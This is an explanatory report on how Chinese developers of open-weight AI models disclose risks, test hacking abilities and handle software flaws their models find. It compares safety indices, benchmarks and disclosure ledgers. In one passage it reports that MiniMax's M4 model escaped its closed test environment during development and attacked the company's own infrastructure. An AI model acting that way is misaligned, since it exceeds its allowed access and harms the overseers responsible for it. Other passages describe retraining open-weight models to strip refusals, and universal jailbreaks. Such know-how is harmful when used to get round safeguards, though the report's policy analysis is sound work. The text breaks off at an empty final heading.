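# How Chinese AI developers disclose risks and release open-weight models, and which rules apply

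## Open-weight models, the Chinese companies that publish them, and two kinds of disclosure

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Chinese companies publish many of the most capable open-weight models, and businesses and programmers in much of the world build on them. During 2026, some of these models became able to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Governments, including China's, took notice, and the companies began to explain more about what their models can do and to hold some of them back. The companies' choices and the laws that affect them depend on the technical fact that anyone who has a model's weights has the model itself.

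### What a developer publishes and what it keeps

A language model turns text into more text through a very long calculation, and its weights (also called parameters) are the numbers used in that calculation. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, example by example, until the output is useful. The weights hold everything the model has learned. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) compares the model to a brain and the weights to the values wired inside it. Anyone who has the file of weights needs only free software and enough hardware to run the model. DeepSeek's download page for its newest model includes the few lines of commands needed to do this.

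Open-source software discloses more than an open-weight model does. Its publisher releases the human-readable code, so anyone can study the program and rebuild it. The publisher of an open-weight model withholds the training data, the pipelines that prepared the data and the training code, as the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) points out. Chinese officials and companies mostly write "open source" anyway. Without the training data and code, outsiders are limited in what they can check. For example, Tencent announced in November that it had filtered exploit development and penetration testing (practice attacks on a system) out of the training material for its Hy4 model, according to The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Outsiders can download Hy4 and test how well it hacks, but they cannot look through the training data to see what is missing.

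Open-weight models also differ in their licences. The standard open-source licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, let anyone use and modify the work, commercially or not. Moonshot AI wrote its own licence for Kimi K3, which it launched in July 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* describes the licence as largely MIT in spirit, with extra duties for big companies. The programmer Willison (2026) gives Moonshot credit for consistently calling K3 "open weight", never "open source", in its own materials.

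A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface (API). The developer sees every request and can refuse some of them, close an account, or change the model overnight. For example, DeepSeek (2026) announced on 10 September that, from 14 September, it would send all requests for its older V4-Pro model to the newer V4.1-Flash. Customers who depended on V4-Pro through DeepSeek's API had four days' notice, while those who had downloaded its weights could keep running the model themselves.

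A model can be both hosted and open-weight. Kimi K3 was only a hosted model for its first eleven days. Then Moonshot published the weights, and since then people have been able to use it either way.

### Why nobody can recall a release

Developers use several safeguards against misuse of a hosted model. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter incoming requests, and monitor accounts for suspicious patterns. The filters and monitoring run on the developer's machines, so they don't apply to copies of the model that others download and run themselves. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

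Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that removing an open-weight model's safeguards takes little expertise or money. They point to thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" variants on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, whose makers deliberately removed every guardrail. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in July 2025 for additional safety testing, but hundreds of versions without guardrails still appeared after the release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, found signs that GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, resists manipulative prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models. However, CAISI (2026) added that anyone who hosts such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

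On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison found seven providers already selling access to the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. If Moonshot deleted the original file, the providers' customers would notice nothing, because the providers have their own copies. If Moonshot later discovered a dangerous ability in K3, it could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone install it.

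The developer also cannot see what happens on other people's machines. The bank Revolut had 2,000 engineers programming with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on its own servers, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*, and this privacy is much of the attraction for a bank. The journalists Ding and Anderson note that it also attracts hackers, because they can run the model locally and configure it as they like.

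At one byte per weight, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up about 2.8 terabytes, far too much for a home computer, so most people who use the largest models rent access from a host. The host could watch for abuse, but this is a weak check because the developer does not control the host, and an attacker with money can rent hardware and run the model unobserved. Small models can be run without a host at all. One with 35 billion parameters takes up about 35 gigabytes, which a single well-equipped workstation can hold.

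### Six developers and their current models

Stanford researchers count at least a dozen Chinese institutions that produce state-of-the-art models, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Six companies matter most here. The model sizes below are total parameters. Several of the models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a few of many sub-networks process each word fragment. For instance, MiniMax reports that M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, of which 66 billion are active at a time. The total determines how much memory a model needs, while the active number is more closely related to what it costs to run.

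- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou startup, became famous with its R1 model in early 2025. Its current model, V4.1-Flash, has 552 billion parameters and an MIT licence. It is the smallest of a new family, and a larger V4.1-Pro is still to come.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models, among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world. Its flagship since 16 November, Qwen4-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters and closed weights, unlike the Qwen flagships before it, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. In early December Alibaba did open a much smaller relative, Qwen4-35B-A3B, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips*.
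- Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes Kimi. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights followed the hosted version in early November. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* sets out two conditions in its licence. A company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display the model's name.
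- Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, makes GLM. It launched GLM-5.4, with about 750 billion parameters, on 23 November and intends to publish the weights once it has finished its safety measures, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化* (2026). For GLM-5.3, whose weights also came some weeks after the hosted model, Z.ai gave up the MIT licence for one that requires a security review of providers with more than $10 billion in revenue.
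- MiniMax, a Shanghai company with shares listed in Hong Kong, unveiled M4 on 3 December. It hopes to publish the weights within a few weeks, after internal and outside safety reviews. The weights of a smaller model, M3.1 Flash, with 428 billion parameters, have been public since October, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026).
- Tencent, the company behind WeChat, launched Hy4 on 4 November and released the weights on 20 November under Apache 2.0, together with a safety evaluation card. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) gives its language component 770 billion parameters.

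As of early December 2026, anyone can download the current models of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Tencent. The other three companies became known for releasing open weights, but for now they offer their newest flagship models only through their own services.

The most careful public estimate of how these models compare with American ones is probably CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and rated it on par overall with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. In hacking and other cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It therefore trailed the American models by about six months overall and about four months in cyber tasks.

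Later models may have narrowed the gap. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). In Moonshot's own tests on Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just below Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But companies choose which of their own results to advertise, and MiniMax conceded in December that M4 is still well behind the best foreign models. The comparison also leaves out models that American companies haven't released to the general public, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations may use. The evidence supports only a rough estimate that Chinese models are some months behind the public American ones.

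### Why they give the weights away

A company in second or third place has trouble selling a closed product at the leader's price. Openness gave the Chinese developers another way to compete. According to ChinaTalk, it won them trust, worldwide adoption and brand recognition but lost them revenue. They can still earn some money, because most users do not want to run a giant model themselves and will pay for a hosted one. People's Daily lists cloud services, agent platforms and fine-tuning (adapting a model to a customer's task) as ways to earn money from a model that is free to download. Moonshot's licence protects this kind of income by requiring companies to sign an agreement if they would sell access to Kimi in competition with Moonshot.

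Once several companies give their models away, it gets harder for the rest to charge for theirs. Baidu's chief executive had argued for closed models, but in June 2025 the company released Ernie 4.5 openly. The Stanford analysis, as reported by The Decoder, attributes this change to pressure from open competitors. Releasing models openly did win Chinese developers users. They accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly ahead of American developers at 15.8%, and in July 2026 Xinhua cited a figure of 41% for the preceding year. Downloads are only a loose measure of use, but 63% of the new fine-tuned models on the platform in September 2025 were also built on Chinese models.

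The Chinese state has its own reasons to support open-weight models. Xinhua, the official news agency, presents them as a way to close an "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries, and contrasts them with a Western approach in which a few companies keep the technology to themselves. This is an argument for Chinese influence as much as for generosity, and the models' low prices make it persuasive. On 17 July 2026, the day after Kimi K3 appeared, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", The Wire China reports. In the same speech, he warned about how fast AI is advancing.

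On 16 October the commerce ministry published Announcement 48, which proposes export controls on technologies including the weights of the largest and best Chinese models. Ding and Anderson see the autumn's more cautious releases, including Qwen4-Max, in this context. Xataka is more suspicious and treats safety as the official justification for charging customers. Z.ai had been raising prices since GLM-5.1, and with GLM-5.4 customers must pay first and wait for the weights. Both accounts can be true, because a company that gains commercially from a delay may still have a real safety problem to fix. The delay alone does not show which motive weighed more.

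### One flaw and two kinds of disclosure

The safety problem is mostly one of dual use, meaning that the same capability can serve both protection and harm. Suppose a tool reads the code of a small software library for opening image files, of the kind that thousands of products include. It finds that a picture with a false length in its header makes the program write outside its own memory. The tool does the same work to find this flaw whether a maintainer or an attacker is using it. The library's maintainers can then fix the flaw by adding a check, while an attacker can build an exploit, which is working code that uses a flaw to attack a system. In this case, the exploit would be a picture that takes over the computer of whoever opens it.

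MiniMax says that, during development, its M4 model found many previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source code used in real products. The model also chained several flaws together, broke out of the closed environment it was running in and attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026). MiniMax reduced some of these abilities in the public version and reserves a second version, called Cyber, for security researchers whose institutions pass its vetting.

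A developer in this position has two separate kinds of disclosure to make. Model disclosure is what it publishes about a model's abilities, risks, tests and safeguards. Vulnerability disclosure means telling the maker of some software, and later the public, about a security flaw in it. In the case of the image library, the developer would use model disclosure to tell everyone that the new model can find memory errors in widely used code, how often it succeeds, and what the developer has done to prevent abuse. It would use vulnerability disclosure to tell the library's maintainers, and at first nobody else, which line of code is wrong. The period of secrecy that gives them time to fix the flaw is called an embargo. Model disclosure benefits from a wide audience from the start, but the details of a flaw do damage if they reach a wide audience before the fix does.

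A developer can therefore do well at one kind of disclosure and badly at the other. It might publish a frank, detailed report on its model that includes the faulty line and a working exploit as evidence, before anyone has told the maintainers. Customers and regulators would learn a great deal about the model, but every user of the library would be exposed to attack. Or it might report the flaw privately, wait for the repair, and then release the weights with only a page of coding scores. The library would be safe, but the people who download the model wouldn't know what it can do to other software.

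MiniMax's account of M4 is fairly candid model disclosure, since the company reported that its own product had attacked it. Mediasat did not report whether the maintainers of the affected code heard about the flaws. Z.ai alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, according to Ding and Anderson. Model disclosure was the weak point in 2025, when DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models about as capable as OpenAI's gpt-oss within weeks of that model's release. OpenAI had trained its model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become, and Özcan and colleagues found that the two Chinese companies presented no comparable evaluation.

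An open-weight developer faces both duties at once on the day of release. Once the weights are public, anyone can use the model to search the same image library and may well find the same flaw, even if the developer has agreed to an embargo with the maintainers. In practice, the flaw therefore needs to be fixed by the release date.

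## What Chinese developers publish about the risks of their models

People who want to build on an open-weight model, or who worry about how others will use it, at first depend on what its developer publishes. Developers always publish scores for how good the model is. Adequate disclosure also covers how dangerous the model could be and why the developer thinks releasing it is still justified. It has six parts: tests of dangerous capabilities, tests of safeguards, a threshold for release, who decides whether to release, outside review and incident reports.

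### What an adequate disclosure contains

OpenAI has published something on all six parts, and its documents on GPT-5.5, a hosted model, are a useful example. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades and compares nine AI companies, summarises these documents.

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 problems in virology and laboratory work and compared some of its answers with those of PhD scientists. It also had the model attack 15 simulated networks and look for flaws in widely used, well-defended software. In the hacking tests, OpenAI included a version of the model that refuses less often, because refusals can hide what the model is able to do. Open-weight developers have even more reason to test such a version, since anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals.

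Safeguard tests measure how well refusals, filters and monitoring withstand attempts to get around them. OpenAI runs a bounty programme for people who find a "universal jailbreak", a prompting method that defeats the model's biology safeguards across many questions. The developer of a hosted model can patch this kind of weakness. For an open-weight model, a more informative test measures how much retraining it takes to undo the refusals.

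A threshold is a test result that would make a company hold a model back or strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, and rated GPT-5.5 High for both biology and hacking. It rated the model below Critical in hacking because GPT-5.5 could not, on its own, produce complete working attacks on well-defended real targets. This explanation shows readers roughly where OpenAI drew the line, even if they disagree with it.

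The disclosure should also name the people who apply the threshold. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group applies it, but the company's leaders can override the group, which the Index's reviewers criticise. Outside review means that people who don't work for the developer test the model or check the developer's own tests. SecureBio, Irregular and the American and British government testing bodies all tested GPT-5.5. The reviewers still doubted how independent such testing is when the developer pays for it, and OpenAI's outside tests finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely. Incident reports describe actual cases in which people misused the model or the model did something it shouldn't have. OpenAI regularly reports on malicious uses it has disrupted.

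### Early promises

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance. They pledged to test their models for severe threats, to build organisations responsible for safety, and to be open about the risks of their most advanced models. The commitments did not lead the companies to publish rules of their own. By June 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai still had no safety framework, meaning a public document that sets out a company's thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. The Index gave these three a little credit for signing general commitments, which one of its reviewers called "generic and used only as a reference".

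DeepSeek went further in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on the R1 model with a safety report in the supplementary material. DeepSeek had tested R1 on public and in-house sets of harmful questions, in several languages and against jailbreaks. It rated the model's own safety as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and much better with a separate risk control system. That system screens conversations on DeepSeek's service, so it does not come with the weights. DeepSeek acknowledged in the paper that jailbreaks could extract dangerous content and that retraining could weaken the model's protections.

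This was a real, peer-reviewed safeguard test, but it appeared eight months after DeepSeek released the weights, and the company does not seem to publish such tests regularly. For V4, its flagship in the spring of 2026, the Index found no mention of tests for biological, chemical or hacking risks.

The most complete Chinese template is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. It proposes red lines that no model should cross, and yellow lines that serve as early warnings, for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. A company could have adopted it with few changes, but the three Chinese companies in the Index had published no framework of any kind by June 2026. Concordia also runs a platform that monitors model risks. In July 2026 its newsletter, *AI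 Safety in China*, announced the platform's second version and reported that several models had crossed a key threshold.

### What the Index found in the spring of 2026

The table sets three Chinese flagships beside GPT-5.5, using the evidence that the Future of Life Institute had collected by 3 June 2026.

| | DeepSeek V4 | Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Max | Z.ai GLM-5 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
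| Biological and chemical tests | None mentioned | None mentioned | Safety evaluations took place, no details | Virology, laboratory protocols, DNA design and more |
| Hacking tests | None mentioned | None mentioned | One score, 43.2% on CyberGym, given as a measure of performance | Hacking contests, simulated networks, real software |
| Threshold for release | No published framework | No published framework | No published framework | Rated High, below Critical |
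| Who decides | No published governance structure | No published governance structure, though both the Qwen team and Alibaba's security team work on safety | No published governance structure | Safety Advisory Group, which leaders can override |
| Outside review | Little or nothing to assess | Little or nothing to assess | Little or nothing to assess | SecureBio, Irregular, US and UK government testers |

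The entries on outside review reflect the reviewers' verdict on these companies' risk assessment as a whole, including outside testing. The reviewers found somewhat more to praise on safeguards and incidents. They credited Z.ai with a meaningful system for responding to incidents, and Alibaba with openness about its models' tendency to misbehave. They also thought Alibaba had properly handled a case in which its AI acted without permission.

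Z.ai published GLM-5's hacking score, but in a form that is not much use as a warning. Its technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), highlights that the model is the first with open weights to reach 50 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, and presents its 43.2% on CyberGym, a hacking test, as another strength. Z.ai did not say what an attacker could do with a model that scores 43.2%, or what score would be too high.

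The Index grades companies on such evidence. Seven experts assess them on 37 indicators in six areas, and the institute averages the experts' marks on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba 0.87, both a D-, while DeepSeek got an F with 0.47. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment and did slightly better on information sharing, where Z.ai and Alibaba received a D and DeepSeek a D-. Some companies outside China also scored poorly. France's Mistral came last, with 0.33, and Elon Musk's xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba.

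The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported "promising signs of improvement" at some companies in the lower group. Six months later, Z.ai's grade had fallen from a D to a D- and DeepSeek's from a D to an F, while Alibaba's was unchanged.

The grades measure more than disclosure. One indicator, for example, is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which is a matter of opinion. The evidence is also limited to public documents and a questionnaire that, among the Chinese companies, only Z.ai answered. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume official reports are truthful.

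The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from training data and computing power to how people use the model, with one point for each yes. In the December 2025 edition, DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, compared with 35 for OpenAI and an average of about 41. The two indices don't contradict each other, because a company can earn many points on this one by explaining how it built a model, without publishing any test of what the model could do if misused.

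Several Chinese companies have disclosed more since June, mostly about hacking. Examples include Tencent's safety card for Hy4 and MiniMax's account of the attack by M4, which amounts to an incident report, something Chinese disclosures had mostly lacked. Concordia's October briefs covered the limits Moonshot had put on Kimi's offensive cyber abilities and DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a good score. DeepSeek still promotes its releases mainly on performance. When it updated V4.1-Flash in October, it advertised better benchmark scores, faster work and shorter outputs, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*.

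### GLM-5.3 and its hacking scores

Z.ai's launch of GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 best shows how far the new openness goes. The company published detailed hacking scores and warned that the model was good enough at finding and exploiting flaws to justify holding back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company also acknowledged it could not control what people did with the model once the weights were out.

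The scores come from three benchmarks, which test different stages of an attack. CyberGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, has 1,507 tasks, each based on a real, already known flaw in one of 188 open-source projects. The model has to write an input, such as a malformed file, that triggers the flaw, and a monitoring tool confirms the resulting memory error. Finding new flaws, which these tasks don't test, is harder. When the benchmark's creators let AI agents search freely, the agents produced 759 crashes, and manual checks of these confirmed nine new flaws, according to the IT firm noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

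ExploitBench starts from 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each one into an attack. The 16 steps begin with crashing the program and go on to reading and changing its memory. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code. A model's score is the average share of steps it completes, so 50% does not mean that it fully exploited half of the flaws. A model can score on the lower steps without ever achieving arbitrary code execution, as Kimi K3 did in a joint American and British test in July.

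ExploitGym measures how many working exploits the model produces within a time limit. Its 869 tasks cover ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel.

| | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 tasks | 105 tasks | 181 tasks | 216 tasks |
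| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 tasks | 130 tasks | 247 tasks | 293 tasks |

Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 matches the best American models at triggering known flaws but is well behind them at building exploits. It also reports that the model's ExploitBench score is more than double that of GLM-5.2 from two months earlier, and that it solved over three times as many ExploitGym tasks in two hours. Z.ai made these gains solely by further training the same base model.

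It is less clear which model the figures in the Anthropic column are for. The Standard, carrying a Reuters report, calls it Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity safeguards of the public version, Fable 5. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, labels the same figures "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". If the figures are for Fable 5, they may understate what Anthropic's model can do and make the gap look smaller than it is, because safeguards can stop a model from attempting tasks it could do.

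Z.ai describes its test settings fairly thoroughly. The card lists the software that ran the model, the limits on its output and the steps taken to prevent cheating, such as blocking most websites. Z.ai adjusted the ExploitGym clock for how fast each model produces text, assuming 115 tokens (word fragments) per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 could therefore write almost three times as much as K3 within the time limit. This is a fair way to compare two hosted services, but its weakness is that someone who runs the weights on their own hardware will get a different speed and perhaps a different result.

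The card does not give the CyberGym difficulty level for GLM-5.3's 84.5%. The benchmark has four levels, which differ in how much the model learns about the flaw beforehand. In the benchmark's original tests, the same model solved 3.45% of tasks at the hardest level and 17.12% at the easiest. On the public leaderboard, GLM-4.7 has 23.5%, GLM-5 has 43.2% and GLM-5.1 has 68.7%, all at the second-hardest level. GLM-5.3 probably took the test at that level too, but it was not on the leaderboard four days after its launch.

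Z.ai called the model's hacking ability "emergent" and wrote on the model card that it had developed faster than expected. But Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Both can be true, since a company can train for an ability and still be surprised by how strong it becomes. Knowing how much of the gain came from this practice would help readers judge the risk, because a developer can leave out the practice far more easily than it can prevent hacking ability from developing as a side effect of learning to program.

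Measured against the six parts, the card covers one half of one part, namely dangerous capabilities in hacking. It leaves out the following:

- Any test for biological or chemical dangers.
- Any measure of how well the safeguards work. Z.ai told the press that it screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and trains it to reject malicious tasks, but the card has no refusal rates and no test of how easily retraining removes the refusals.
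- A score or finding that would have kept the weights from coming out at all.
- The person or committee that approved the release.
- Hacking results from outsiders. The firm Proximal ran one of the coding tests and Artificial Analysis a test of office work, while Z.ai ran all three hacking tests on GLM-5.3 itself.
- Any incidents during development or early use, or a statement that there were none.

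Z.ai cited its security assessments as a reason for the two-week delay. The model card, which is on the same page as the weights, contains nothing about the results of those assessments.

### Does "not published" mean "not tested"?

These gaps do not prove that the companies skipped the tests. According to the Index, Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final safety evaluations, but the details of the evaluations on biological and chemical risk are not public. DeepSeek published a full safety report with its *Nature* paper eight months after R1 came out. Until then, an outsider might have assumed that it had no safety results to show. DeepSeek may have run those tests before the release or only afterwards.

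Chinese companies also report to regulators, because national rules require security assessments and filings before a company offers a generative AI service in China. CAICT, a state-affiliated research academy, also runs safety assessments and has invited companies to register for them, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A company that has already satisfied its regulator may see little to gain from publishing the same material for foreign critics. The Future of Life Institute suggests that different regulatory expectations may partly explain why Chinese companies make so few voluntary commitments.

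But private reports may not cover these dangers. Chinese regulators focus on information security and on whether a model's answers follow the state's content rules, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Index found no binding national rule or standard, as of June, that explicitly addressed the risks of the most advanced models. A company could therefore file a detailed report on political content without having tested whether its model can write exploits.

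The Asia Society also found that the leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. A lab with that attitude has little reason to run tests that no rule requires. Several people at the conference argued that American chip restrictions leave Chinese labs with fewer resources for testing. That argument serves anyone who wants the restrictions lifted, but if it is right, some of the tests missing from the labs' publications were never run.

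Some Chinese testing of models for misuse is public. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a state-affiliated think tank examined coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Because an outside body did the testing, the findings can't show what the developers knew when they released their models.

When a model card doesn't mention a risk test, it is therefore fairest to treat the testing as unknown rather than assume that none was done. Users still can't distinguish a careful company that keeps its results private from a careless one that has none. Özcan and colleagues made this point about DeepSeek and Alibaba in 2025, noting that the companies may have judged their releases safe but outsiders couldn't verify it.

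Open weights partly make up for the secrecy. Once a model is public, anyone with enough hardware can test its capabilities and try to break its safeguards without the developer's permission. But testers cannot work out from the weights what threshold the company used, who approved the release or what went wrong along the way. Their tests also come after the release, when people can already download the model. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days later.

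## Reporting the software flaws that AI models find

An AI developer can decide how much to publish about its own model, but flaws that the model finds in other people's software normally fall under a custom called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder at first tells only the software's maker. AI models have strained this custom by finding flaws faster than people can check and fix them. In China, finders and makers must also follow national rules from 2021.

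### From finding to public notice

Coordinated disclosure normally goes through six steps:

1. A person or a model finds that some input, such as a malformed picture, makes a program misbehave.
2. The finder checks whether the problem occurs in the current version, whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in practice, and whether somebody has reported it already.
3. The finder sends the maintainers a private report with enough detail to reproduce the problem.
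4. An embargo begins. Google's Project Zero, a well-known team of flaw hunters, normally allows 90 days for a fix.
5. The maintainers release a patch, which is a corrected version of the software.
6. The maintainers or the finder publish a notice. It usually carries a number from the CVE list, the international catalogue of known flaws.

AI developers now follow these steps on a large scale. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that its staff or AI agents find in open-source and commercial software. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives a few dozen major organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. It also uses its models to search open-source code directly.

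Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find. By 2 November 2026, the models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had been reported to maintainers. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unsorted findings. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of these 5,087 reports and, as far as Anthropic knew, had patched 629 of the flaws.

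In May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Just over five months later, the share of reported flaws with a known patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled to almost 4,500.

Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that does not reveal the contents. Once the details become public after the embargo, anyone can check them against the hash to confirm that Anthropic has not changed its account.

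### The work of sorting machine findings

Most of the delay comes from the second step, checking. Of the 759 crashes across 60 projects in the CyberGym study, only 35 still occurred in the latest version of the software. Manual checks left nine new flaws, about one for every 84 crashes. In *GLM-5.3*, noze concludes that a better flaw-finding model mostly moves the bottleneck to the people who check its results.

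The outside firms judged 94% of the Anthropic findings they reviewed to be real, which looks far better than CyberGym's result, but the two aren't directly comparable. CyberGym counted raw crashes, many of which can come from one flaw, while Anthropic's reviewers concentrated on findings that looked serious. The 94% also includes real flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic still describes human review as the step that limits how fast it can report flaws.

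Good instructions to the model reduce the burden. In *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits describes using an OpenAI model to fuzz zlib, a widely used compression library. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see which ones break it. The model soon found a crash, but it could only happen if another program called zlib in an extremely unlikely way. The model recorded the crash as unreachable and went on to find several more serious problems. Trail of Bits credits this to a strict definition of what counted as a finding. The firm warns that without one, agents produce "mountains of noise" with high confidence.

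Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, receive whatever reports the finders send, and some now doubt that embargoes are worth the effort. In the mailing-list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), Jeremy Stanley wrote in April that he was tempted to assume others could easily find any flaw an AI model had found, in which case secrecy would protect nobody. Coopersmith replied that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several programs that run the internet's address system seemed to agree.

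Willy Tarreau, quoted in a message by Ruano Rincón (2026) in the same thread, had already predicted that embargoes would end. He now releases fixes quickly and leaves unneeded details out of the accompanying notes. Yves-Alexis Perez objected that people who build on the software then can't tell which updates matter for security, and sometimes miss a security fix. The discussion took place months before Z.ai published its findings, so it is about AI reports in general rather than Z.ai's.

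### Z.ai's disclosure ledger

Z.ai opened a public register of flaws on 14 August 2026, the day it launched GLM-5.3. When noze read it four days later, the register listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects. Of these, 53 had been disclosed and 2,383 were still under embargo. Axios reported that some of the flaws were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache projects.

Z.ai credits its GLM models with finding the flaws, but the findings also depended on several security teams. Clouditera Security, a Chinese company, submitted 1,364 of them, or 56%. The NASP laboratory at Tsinghua University submitted 325, the AOSP laboratory at Nankai University 212, and NSFOCUS, a large security firm, 205. The remaining 330 came from others. noze therefore treats the total as a measure of a disclosure programme, not of what a model can do alone. A developer with fewer partners might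 report far fewer flaws with the same model.

Accounts differ on how serious the flaws are. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the AI industry, cites Z.ai's launch post for 1,097 issues of "medium-to-high severity". Axios and noze, which both describe the register, count the same 1,097 as critical and high. The register is the better source because it sorts the findings by severity. The launch post's description is also less plausible, because it would mean that more than half of all the findings were neither medium nor high. Its wording may be a loose translation. But neither Axios nor noze reports who assigned the ratings, and whoever finds a flaw may rate it as more severe than the software's maintainer does.

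The launch post also gave the flaws' average age as 26.6 years and dated the oldest to 1981. Linux itself is only 35 years old, so this surprisingly high average may cover only some of the findings.

Z.ai's 53 disclosed findings are not comparable with Anthropic's 5,087, because Anthropic counts a flaw as disclosed once it has told the maintainers, while Z.ai counts flaws that are no longer under embargo. Anthropic's closest figure is the 733 public identifiers that its findings had received by November, but the match is imperfect because one flaw can have two identifiers and some were not yet public.

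Ten days before Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.3's weights, 98% of the findings were still under embargo. Some of those flaws may already have been patched, but the release gave attackers a tool that could help them find any that weren't. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, say Z.ai offered to help maintainers through an "Open Source Shield" programme, under which it would audit selected projects and give their developers access to the model for defensive work.

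### 360 and Tulongfeng

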